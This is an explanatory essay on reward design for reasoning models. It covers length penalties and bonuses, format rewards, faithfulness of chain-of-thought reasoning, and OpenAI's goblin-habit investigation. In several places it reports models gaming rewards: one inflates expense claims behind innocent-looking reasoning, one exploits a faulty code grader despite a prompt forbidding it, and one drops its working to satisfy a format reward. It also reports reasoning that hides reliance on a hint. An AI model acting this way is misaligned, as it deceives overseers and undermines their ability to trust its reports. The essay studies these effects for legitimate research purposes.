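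Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, already produced phrases that suggest reflection, such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero's responses included reflection more often, but those that did weren't necessarily more accurate than those that didn't.

Nohara and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training many versions of three small models with length penalties of different types and strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% without a penalty, when they averaged over 12,000. The pattern also appeared on two coding benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

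When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right, accuracy kept improving with response length, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, and the correct answer is 15. With short reasoning, it answers 12 five times, 15 four times and 20 once. With long reasoning, it still answers 15 four times, but the other six answers all differ from one another. A single answer is right 40% of the time in both cases, but the most common answer is right only with long reasoning.

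So the best reasoning length depends on how people will use the model. If a system samples many answers and takes a vote, longer reasoning keeps helping past the length where it can start to hurt results for a user who sees only one answer.

### Telling useful reasoning from padding

Fatemi and colleagues report that the smaller R1-distilled model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain that gap, so a designer who wants to know how length affects accuracy should compare attempts at the same problem rather than averages over a whole benchmark.

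To investigate why responses grow longer during training, researchers can sample perhaps 64 responses per prompt from several checkpoints, using the same prompts each time, and keep the problems with both right and wrong answers. If the longer attempts at a problem are right more often, the added length is at least partly useful. If right answers stay about the same length while wrong ones keep getting longer, the training loss is a more likely cause.

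Responses that reach the token limit need separate treatment. They are the longest in the sample, and they usually count as wrong only because the model was cut off before stating an answer. Including them makes wrong answers look longer.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) did such tracking in *RL in Name Only?*, although they averaged over a whole test set. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to reach a target number by combining other numbers with basic arithmetic. Under GRPO, right answers got slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then substantially longer. When they fine-tuned the model only on its own right answers, length stayed roughly constant. When they also lowered the probability of wrong answers, length grew as it had under GRPO, which suggests that training on wrong answers caused the growth.

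The model that learned only from right answers solved 53.6% of the test problems, compared with 65.9% for the version that learned from both right and wrong answers and 71.4% for GRPO. With a model a third of that size, learning only from right answers gave the best result of the three methods. The larger model seems to have learned something useful from its wrong answers, so a shorter response isn't automatically better.

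Comparing responses to one prompt still doesn't show what the extra tokens do. A model may write more because it is stuck, in which case stopping it earlier wouldn't help. Two further tests give better evidence. The designer can repeat a short stretch of training with a constant divisor in place of Lᵢ. If responses stop growing longer and accuracy holds, the division by Lᵢ was responsible for the growth. The designer can also cut off the reasoning after, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and make the model answer immediately. If accuracy stops improving after 2,000 tokens, the later tokens weren't helping on those problems.

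### Rewards for format

When a reward combines correctness with format, the format part can take over, because format is much easier to learn than mathematics.

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gives an extreme case. The prompt asked the model to solve grade-school problems step by step and put the final answer between two tags. In one run, the reward depended only on the tags. The share of responses with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of both changes happened by step 20, when format compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

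Once every response has the tags, all the scores are the same and GRPO provides no further training signal, so accuracy doesn't recover. That doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the first place. It may have fallen because responses were limited to 512 tokens and some full solutions were cut off before the closing tag. Skipping the working would then have been the most reliable way to get the reward.

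In a companion run that rewarded only accuracy, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335 and format compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In another, which gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3, accuracy rose to 0.325 and format compliance to 0.838. Each reward was tested in only one run, with a very small model and 100 training problems, so the large changes are more trustworthy than the small ones.

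In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing its answer in valid mathematical notation, whether or not the answer was correct. For about 15 training steps, the model improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers. It then stalled, but its average score on three benchmarks had risen from 36.6% to 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for the model rewarded for correct answers. Adding a bonus for responses of moderate length raised the average to 56.8%.

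A reward that never checks an answer can't have taught the model much mathematics. The prompt template, the standard text placed around each question, probably explains much of the gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the same model before any reinforcement learning. It solved 50.6% of a set of 500 problems with the usual template and 69.0% with no template. Xin's format reward raised accuracy on that set from 50.8% to 72.6%, so most of the improvement may have been the model regaining ability that the template had suppressed.

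Other models depended more on having their answers checked. A Llama model with extra mathematical training rose from 18.7% to 30.4% with the format reward, and to 38.7% with the reward for correctness. Xin and colleagues narrowed this gap with the length bonus, which brought the model to 35.7%. A format reward seems to help when a model can already solve the problems but presents its answers badly. The half-billion-parameter model had already been instruction-tuned and solved fewer than a quarter of its problems, so it had less hidden ability for the reward to bring out.

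A small format bonus can still have a large influence on training. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, and the four with the right format get a bonus of 0.3. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, both 0.15 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers were right and four were wrong. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, format is therefore the only training signal, and it has the same strength as correctness would have. Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would leave the advantages at ±0.15. Giving the bonus only to correct answers would remove the signal from this group altogether.

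A format requirement can also inflate a measured gain in accuracy. In another run of the small experiment, the reward counted an answer as correct only if it appeared between the tags. By that measure, math accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with the tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. But an AI judge that read the final answer wherever it appeared scored the untrained model at 0.460 and the trained one at 0.480, a difference of one problem in 50.

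Looser extraction rules have the opposite problem of accepting wrong responses. One rule marked a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, even if only in the working. About 30% of the responses it marked as correct had a different final answer or none. Designers should therefore measure progress with a different extraction method from the one that computes the reward, and check a sample of responses by hand.

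### Mixed languages

A checker that scores only the final number also gives the same reward whatever language the reasoning is in. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, sometimes within a single response. Fatemi and colleagues list multilingual text among the oddities of R1's reasoning, along with repetition and unnecessary code.

Rewarding correct answers can reinforce other traits of the responses that contain them, including their language. If a model's training data covered some topic better in Chinese than in English, its attempts that switch to Chinese may succeed slightly more often, and the reward will then make switching more common. Switching can also spread without making answers more accurate, because it happened to appear in the responses that succeeded early in training. The reward doesn't discourage switching in either case.

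For R1, DeepSeek's developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. They reported that the reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read.

The loss has two plausible causes. Switching languages may help a model reason, perhaps because one language has a shorter or more familiar expression for an idea. The extra reward may also divert training from correctness. Suppose developers add the language share to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A right answer with 80% of its words in the target language earns 1.8, and a wrong one entirely in that language earns 1, so correctness still matters most. But when all the answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only by language share, just as they differ only by format when all the answers are wrong.

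To find out which reason applies, a designer could take problems that the model usually solves with mixed-language reasoning, translate its partial reasoning into one language, and have it continue from there. If it does just as well, the mixing wasn't helping much.

### Reasoning left over from training

A model may write some reasoning text only because that text used to accompany correct answers. Researchers have called this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with body parts that have lost their function. Such text can become common because rewarding a correct answer also reinforces the reasoning that came with it. If the model later learns to reach those answers without it, a reward for correctness does not discourage the model from writing it.

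In one experiment, a model approved or rejected loan applications and earned reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. After training, researchers made it decide without writing out any reasoning first. It usually made the same decisions and was slightly less accurate, so it could evidently apply most of the rule without written reasoning.

The same process can make a model's written reasoning a poor guide to how it decides. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income. A model that mentions income will probably argue for approving people who earn more, which loses reward. Training therefore discourages it from mentioning income, even as it learns to base its decisions on income. With a more sensible rule, mentioning income would lead to the right decision more often, so the model would learn to do it more.

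One objection is that loan decisions are too easy to tell us much about hard problems. A model can check an applicant against a simple rule in a single step, but it can't work through a long proof that way. The models Nohara trained with the strongest length penalties often lost accuracy, so at least some of their reasoning had been helping them answer correctly.

Critics have also questioned whether useless text would survive ordinary training. In the loan experiment, extra words did not reduce the model's reward. A token limit or length penalty would create pressure to remove them. Some of the other examples come from unusual settings, such as training that also penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. In one informal experiment of that kind, a model received more reward for larger expense claims but lost reward for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate its claims while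 writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the researcher deleted the reasoning.

A model that answers correctly without reasoning may still use its reasoning when it has some, because it may have two ways of reaching the same decision. The small loss of accuracy in the loan experiment is also ambiguous, because the model had never practised answering immediately and might have done worse for that reason alone.

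In a better test, the designer edits the reasoning in a finished response so that it supports a different answer, then has the model write only the final answer. If the answer changes with the edit, the model was using the reasoning. If the model keeps giving its original answer across many edits, the reasoning was probably left over from training, at least for that kind of problem.

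## Adding a reward or penalty for length

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that, even with a corrected loss, a reward for correctness is the same for a right answer of 2,000 tokens as for one of 50. Developers who want shorter reasoning therefore often add a length term to the reward. Others add a term that rewards longer reasoning when the model is failing. The designs differ mainly in which responses the term applies to, and this choice affects more than length.

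### A flat cost per token

The simplest design charges for every token, whether or not the answer is right:

R = C − cL

A simple length penalty gives a response 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a fixed amount for each token. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a version that subtracts 0.5 times the response's length divided by the maximum length, and gives no reward for correctness to responses that hit the limit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained this way on a yes-or-no task about stories, became more accurate and more concise. The researchers suspected that the penalty would be hard to balance for long-form writing.

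A flat penalty is easy to interpret because it sets how much reward a model loses per thousand tokens. But it can make guessing earn more than working through a problem. Suppose the maximum length is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1, and a question has four options. A guess after 400 tokens is right 25% of the time and loses 0.05 to the penalty, so it earns 0.20 on average. Working through the problem in 3,200 tokens loses 0.40, so it must succeed more than 60% of the time to earn more than guessing. If it succeeds half the time, guessing earns more reward even though it halves accuracy.

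The length penalty also applies when every answer in a group is wrong. The shortest wrong answer then gets the highest reward, so training reinforces giving up early. Shorter attempts solve fewer hard problems, which produces more groups with no correct answer and more pressure to shorten. This loop is one plausible cause of trajectory collapse, in which an always-on penalty shortens responses until accuracy breaks down. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes that Short-RL, a 2025 method that applies the length penalty only to correct answers, made training more stable, but leaves open why.

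With a learned reward model in place of C, a flat cost shortened answers but also made them overconfident, as Lamparth and colleagues found.

A method called ALP, which Nohara and colleagues tested, lowers the price on hard problems:

R = C − βL × max(a, 1/G)

Here the constant β sets the overall size of the length penalty, a is the share of the group's answers that are right, and G is the number of responses. With eight responses, the penalty for a given length is eight times as large on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once or never. Wrong answers still lose reward for length, so the loop is weaker but remains. If the loss divides advantages by their standard deviation, a group in which every answer is wrong pushes the model towards brevity at full strength, however small the penalty is.

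### Penalising only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty only to correct answers:

R = accuracy × (1 − α σ(z)), where z = (L − μ)/s

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. The function σ, the same one as in the Bradley–Terry formula, keeps the penalty between 0 and α.

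With alpha at 0.4, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.89. One of average length earns 0.80, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so a group with only wrong answers creates no pressure to shorten. Even an extremely long correct answer earns at least 0.6, which is more than any wrong answer earns.

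Comparing answers to the same prompt also keeps answers to hard problems, which may need thousands of tokens, from being penalized more than answers to easy ones. But however short the answers become, some are still longer than average and lose reward, so the pressure to shorten them never ends.

This term interacts badly with standard GRPO. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are right, with four a standard deviation shorter than average and four a standard deviation longer. Their advantages are about +0.09 and −0.09. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns them into +1 and −1, just as it does with a small format bonus. Lowering alpha to 0.05 shrinks the original advantages to about ±0.01 but leaves the divided ones at ±1, so changing alpha has no effect on that group.

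Arora and Zanette derive the same result for rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. These rewards have a mean of 1 − α/2 and a standard deviation of α/√12. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, whatever the value of α. When they trained with this division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, and they left it out of their main experiments.

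Those experiments trained two models distilled from DeepSeek R1 for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. The table gives the larger model's accuracy and average response length on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH-500) and competition problems (AIME 2024).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
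| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

An alpha of 0.1 cut the number of tokens on MATH-500 by 30% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. At 0.4, accuracy fell ten points on both MATH-500 and the grade-school problems, and answers to the grade-school problems shrank to about a fifteenth of their original length. The competition test has only 30 problems, so its results are too noisy to rank the settings.

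The researchers also prove that the penalty need not reduce accuracy. But the proof assumes that training can find a policy that answers every prompt correctly, and none of these runs found one. The researchers suggest that at 0.4 the responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

Some methods limit this risk. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that caps the reward for shortening, to prevent length from collapsing early in training, and another that adjusts the penalty as accuracy changes. DRPO, which Nohara and colleagues also tested, weights each correct answer by exp((1 − L/M)/λ), where L is the answer's length, M is the maximum length and λ is a setting. Shorter correct answers get more weight, but training still pushes the model towards every correct answer. By contrast, a long correct answer can have a negative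 advantage under Arora and Zanette's reward, as in the group of eight.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only the tokens that come after the first correct answer in the reasoning. A check that catches a mistake comes before that point, so it isn't penalised. But the model can't tell during use which of its answers is correct, and it may learn to check less in general.

### Limits and targets

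A length limit doesn't change the reward for responses that stay below it. If the limit is 8,000 tokens, right answers of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens get the same reward, and a response that runs over gets none. The designer can set the limit from the budget for running the model.

Capping the length of a model's answers works less well than training it to give shorter ones. When Arora and Zanette cut off their larger model at 8,000 tokens without this training, it scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with an average of 3,321 tokens. The version trained with an alpha of 0.1 gave shorter and more accurate answers.

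In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a length limit as the only length penalty during training. They report cutting output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods, and they attribute earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than crude penalties. Among other changes, they normalised rewards over the whole batch of prompts, which should prevent a tiny difference within one group from becoming a full-strength signal.

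A length limit can also fail to keep responses short. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models that had already learned to write long reasoning. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and limited responses to about 16,000 tokens. Responses grew until many exceeded the limit, and accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero. The share of responses over the limit eventually levelled off below 100%, which suggests that losing the reward did restrain length, but only after much of the drop in accuracy.

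A target length suits users better than a general penalty if they need to choose how long a model reasons. The survey describes LCPO, in which the prompt includes an instruction to think for a given number of tokens and part of the reward depends on meeting that target. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* proposes a reward that changes abruptly at the target length. Arora and Zanette acknowledge that their alpha can't set a precise length. But if the reward also penalises responses that are shorter than the target, the model has an incentive to pad its responses to easy questions.

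### A bonus for longer reasoning

To stop the runaway growth, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that favours short right answers and long wrong ones. The idea is that a model should stop early when it has solved a problem and keep working when it hasn't. The reward follows a cosine curve:

R(L) = r₁ + ½(r₀ − r₁)(1 + cos(πL/M))

where r₀ is the reward at length zero, r₁ is the reward at the maximum length M, and right and wrong answers have different values of each. With Llama-3.1-8B, this kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the simple reward for correctness and improved results on other benchmarks.

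With enough training, though, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches.

Under the formula, repetition can raise the average reward on hard questions. Suppose the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as the response lengthens, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to 0, with a maximum of 16,000 tokens. Stretching a response from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raises the reward for a wrong answer from −0.85 to −0.15 and lowers the reward for a right one from 0.93 to 0.57. If the extra text doesn't affect correctness, the longer response has a higher average reward whenever the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. Yeo and colleagues likewise observed more upward pressure on length and more repetition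 when training accuracy was low.

Penalising repeated sequences of tokens reduced the problem. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than as one deduction for the whole response, presumably because the model could learn exactly what to avoid. Training with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better benchmark results.

The bonus's effect also depends on its settings. When the researchers made the reward for a correct answer increase with length, responses grew explosively. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also made reasoning longer. The researchers compare this to risk aversion, since the model then has to be more confident in an answer before it is worth stopping.

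*Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes a second use of the cosine reward. The model's developers saw responses gradually get longer and took this as evidence of more thorough reasoning. Length alone can't show that, because repetition would also make responses longer.

### Shortcuts and terse refusals

Training on mathematics can also change how a model does unrelated work. In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers looked for such side effects of a length penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's problems, using the same reward, and also tested models from the original study.

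The researchers used a version of GRPO with eight responses per prompt, a small KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. For Qwen3-4B, they updated only a small set of added weights. Most comparisons used 100 training steps with alpha at 0.4. They trained the most heavily compressed model for another 60 steps with alpha at 0.6, but could not get its output below about 15% of the original length without reducing its ability. Training did not collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold, although they tried each problem only once per checkpoint.

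In one test, researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". The original model found it in 94% of attempts by going through the text word by word. After training with the penalty, the model succeeded in 84%. In half of its failures, it checked the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

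With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the mathematics training.

A coding test did include a model trained without the penalty. Each task was to turn one method of a Python class into a standalone function and return all the code. On two of the tasks, the most compressed model often wrote the new function correctly but stopped copying the class where the old method had been, leaving out later methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered completely. The model had learned to skip copying rather than editing, but a user who pasted its output over the original file would still lose working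 code. An AI judge that read the model's reasoning couldn't predict the omissions.

On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three models trained with the penalty also refused tersely more often and explained their refusals less often. Their compliance rates changed little, and in different directions for different models. In 100 ordinary chat conversations, an AI judge found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information between Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty and without it.

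Rewarding short correct answers made the word "wait" rarer per token, as the covariance rule from the Price equation predicts. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest used "wait" more often per token than the shortest did, so a reward that favours the short ones should lower that rate.

### Whether shorter reasoning hides the use of a hint

Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. A length penalty could make that harder by discouraging the model from mentioning something that influenced its answer. In the usual test, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with a hint, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

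Arora and Zanette reported that models trained with the penalty acknowledged the hint less often. The 2026 project found the opposite on 5,000 questions. The model acknowledged the hint more often as the penalty and the number of training steps increased, roughly in line with how much its mathematics answers had shortened.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups counted admissions. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers had an AI judge decide whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that the professor favours B but that it should work the problem out independently, and then answers B, the keyword search counts this as an admission but the judge doesn't.

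Both counts can be right. Suppose a model switches to the suggested answer 100 times. Before training with the penalty, its reasoning mentions the hint 60 times and relies on it openly in 20 of those. After training, it mentions the hint 45 times and relies on it openly in 30. In this invented example, mentions fall by a quarter while open reliance rises by half. The later researchers found the same kind of split when they applied both methods to Arora and Zanette's models. The keyword search largely reproduced the original results, and the judge found that open reliance increased.

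Moving the hint between the start, middle and end of the prompt also changed the rates considerably, so two studies can disagree even if they count the same way. Both include only answers that switched, and the length penalty may change which questions produce a switch.

The later researchers checked whether the increase came only from the model writing shorter responses, which might acknowledge hints more often anyway. They grouped responses by length and used the original model's rate in each group to predict the overall rate for the new mix of lengths. The change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained in the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B model.

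They also showed each model its own earlier reasoning and asked whether the hint had influenced its answer. They asked the question in both positive and negated forms to guard against a habit of saying yes. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to report using it. This was still true when both models read the original model's reasoning.

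Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the reasoning may be incomplete rather than misleading. They found that models mentioned hints much more often when given more computation to answer. A penalty that shortens reasoning could therefore reduce mentions just by leaving less room for them. That would explain the keyword result but not the increase in open reliance. The 2026 project found no convincing cause for that increase.

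The question is still open. In another experiment, on a different set of questions, length-penalised training reduced accuracy only slightly but made reasoning less faithful. All the models in the 2026 project were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### What to measure before and after

Before adding a length term, the designer can predict its side effects from samples of the starting model, as with any other reward. A length penalty is likely to reduce whatever is more common in long correct answers than in short ones, such as checking, caveats or explored alternatives. The designer should also calculate the reward for a quick guess, a long failure and a long success, as in the examples above, to see whether the term ever rewards giving up or padding.

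Measuring the effect of a length term requires a second training run that is identical except for that term. In Arora and Zanette's experiment, training without the length penalty (alpha = 0) shortened MATH-500 answers by 17%, so comparing against the untrained model would have overstated how much the penalty shortened them.

It also helps to try several penalty strengths. Nohara and colleagues found that three penalty designs gave a similar relationship between length and accuracy on the same model, but the best strength depended on the method and the model. The designer should measure accuracy on easy problems separately, because a relative penalty can shorten those answers the most. If the system will take a vote among many answers, the designer should measure the vote's accuracy too.

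During training, a rising share of repeated word sequences is an early sign that a length bonus is producing padding. Early signs that a length penalty is causing problems are a rapid fall in answer length and a rise in the number of groups in which every answer is wrong.

The final checks should include tasks where the only safe method is tedious, such as proofreading a long document, copying a file with one change or checking every row of a table. They need enough attempts to reveal a modest loss. Showing a drop from 94% to 89% with evidence as strong as the spelling test gave for its ten-point drop would take more than 300 attempts per model. When testing hints, the designer should report how often each model mentions the hint separately from how often it openly relies on it, keep the hint in the same place, and record how often each model switches its answer.

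## Tracing a model's verbal habit back to its reward

When a finished model has an odd verbal habit, its developer has to work backwards to find the cause, which may lie in a reward, the fine-tuning examples or the pretraining text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful writing style.

### How OpenAI found the source

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time.

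GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures much more often, which led to a second investigation. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's messages. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

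To compare the rates, divide each share of mentions by the matching share of responses. That gives 66.7/2.5, or 26.7, for Nerdy and 33.3/97.5, or 0.34, for everything else. A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response. (One response can mention several goblins, so the share of responses with at least one may differ by less.)

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration of goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt didn't by itself show that a reward was the cause, because the prompt encourages whimsy. A model never trained on the Nerdy reward might also mention goblins more often when given that prompt.

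The team therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine the rewards. They compared responses from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher, with "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets".

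Finally, the team tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Training applied the reward only when the prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was absent. For example, a tripling in both conditions could take mentions from 3 to 9 per 100 Nerdy responses and from 4 to 12 per 10,000 others. This is consistent with a change in weights that the model uses both with and without the prompt. A second reward that favoured goblins everywhere could produce the same pattern, so the argument also depends on the audit of the rewards.

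### What the 76.2% shows

The figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. A tiny bonus in most datasets and a large penalty in the rest would produce the same percentage.

If creature words made no difference to the reward, about half the datasets would show a positive difference by chance. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets are independent, 16 or more would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence about a single reward. It would be weaker if the team had searched through many rewards, since among 20 that creature words didn't affect, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one would show a result this extreme. However, the concentration of goblins had already given the team a reason to suspect this reward, and if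 there were more than 21 datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it. Even among responses to the same task, one that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. The reward may have favoured playfulness and made goblins more common only because they tend to appear in playful responses (trait hitchhiking).

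Editing a response and scoring it again would help distinguish these explanations. In "A little goblin in the cache keeps eating your files," replacing "goblin" with "thief" keeps the metaphor, while changing the sentence to "The cache keeps deleting your files" removes it. If the score falls after the first edit, the reward favours the creature. If it falls only after the second, the reward favours metaphors and would probably have encouraged other images too. OpenAI found that the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests the preference was broader than one word.

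### How rewarded answers become training examples

OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Developers often make fine-tuning data from a model's own responses, as DeepSeek did for R1, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. If reinforcement learning makes a habit more common and developers collect the resulting responses as examples, the next model learns to imitate them and starts its own reinforcement learning with the habit.

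Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of responses, and each round of reinforcement learning triples its frequency. If developers fine-tune every new model on text written by people, each generation starts at 0.1% and ends at 0.3%. If they use the previous model's responses instead, the first three generations end at 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.7%. Removing the reward after the first generation would stop the growth but leave the word at 0.3%, because the next model would still learn it from the first model's responses.

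This could explain why goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5. OpenAI never launched that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't report whether the Nerdy reward was still in use, so the increase could have come from the examples, the reward or both.

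An experiment inspired by the case shows why the examples might matter so much. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that always included "goblin", using one fixed system prompt for each model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and in 51% with other prompts, a gap of 9 percentage points. When the training prompt was for a playful mentor, the gap was 62 points.

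This evidence suggests that a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should appear mostly under that prompt, which fits the 78-fold concentration. The habit should spread much further once goblin answers enter general fine-tuning data without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples rather than a reward, so their experiment is better evidence about this later fine-tuning than about the original reinforcement learning.

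### Whether the repairs removed the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. That drop could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If former Nerdy users had started seeing goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

Removing the reward that favoured mentions of goblins addresses the cause, but only for models trained afterwards. It also removes any useful reinforcement the reward gave the intended style.

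Filtering creature words out of the training data stops one model from passing the habit to the next. But the filter works from a list of words, so it also removes legitimate uses, and OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The filter would also miss any new image the model adopted if it still favoured whimsical metaphors.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 when it added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people noticed the instruction after the model's release but before OpenAI had explained the habit.

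The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency returns when someone removes the instruction, and OpenAI published a command that removes it. The instruction also applies only in software that includes it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) describes users who ran the model through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, and found it calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

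An instruction may not fully override training, even where it applies. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26%, while the original model accepted none. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the same base model learned to exploit a faulty code grader. It exploited the grader in 50% of responses with the training prompt and 54% with a prompt that forbade it. A developer who wants to know whether the next model still has a habit should test it without the instruction.

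The account also leaves the cause less certain than its title implies. OpenAI is describing models it trained itself, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards, data or traffic. It reports percentage changes without the underlying rates, and it describes no experiment that trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. The concentration of goblins, the reward scores and the parallel rise all support OpenAI's explanation, but none of them separates the reward's effect from other possible causes. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a decline in later models wouldn't show which change caused it.

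### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Human preferences may also produce verbal habits. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than humans did when writing abstracts.

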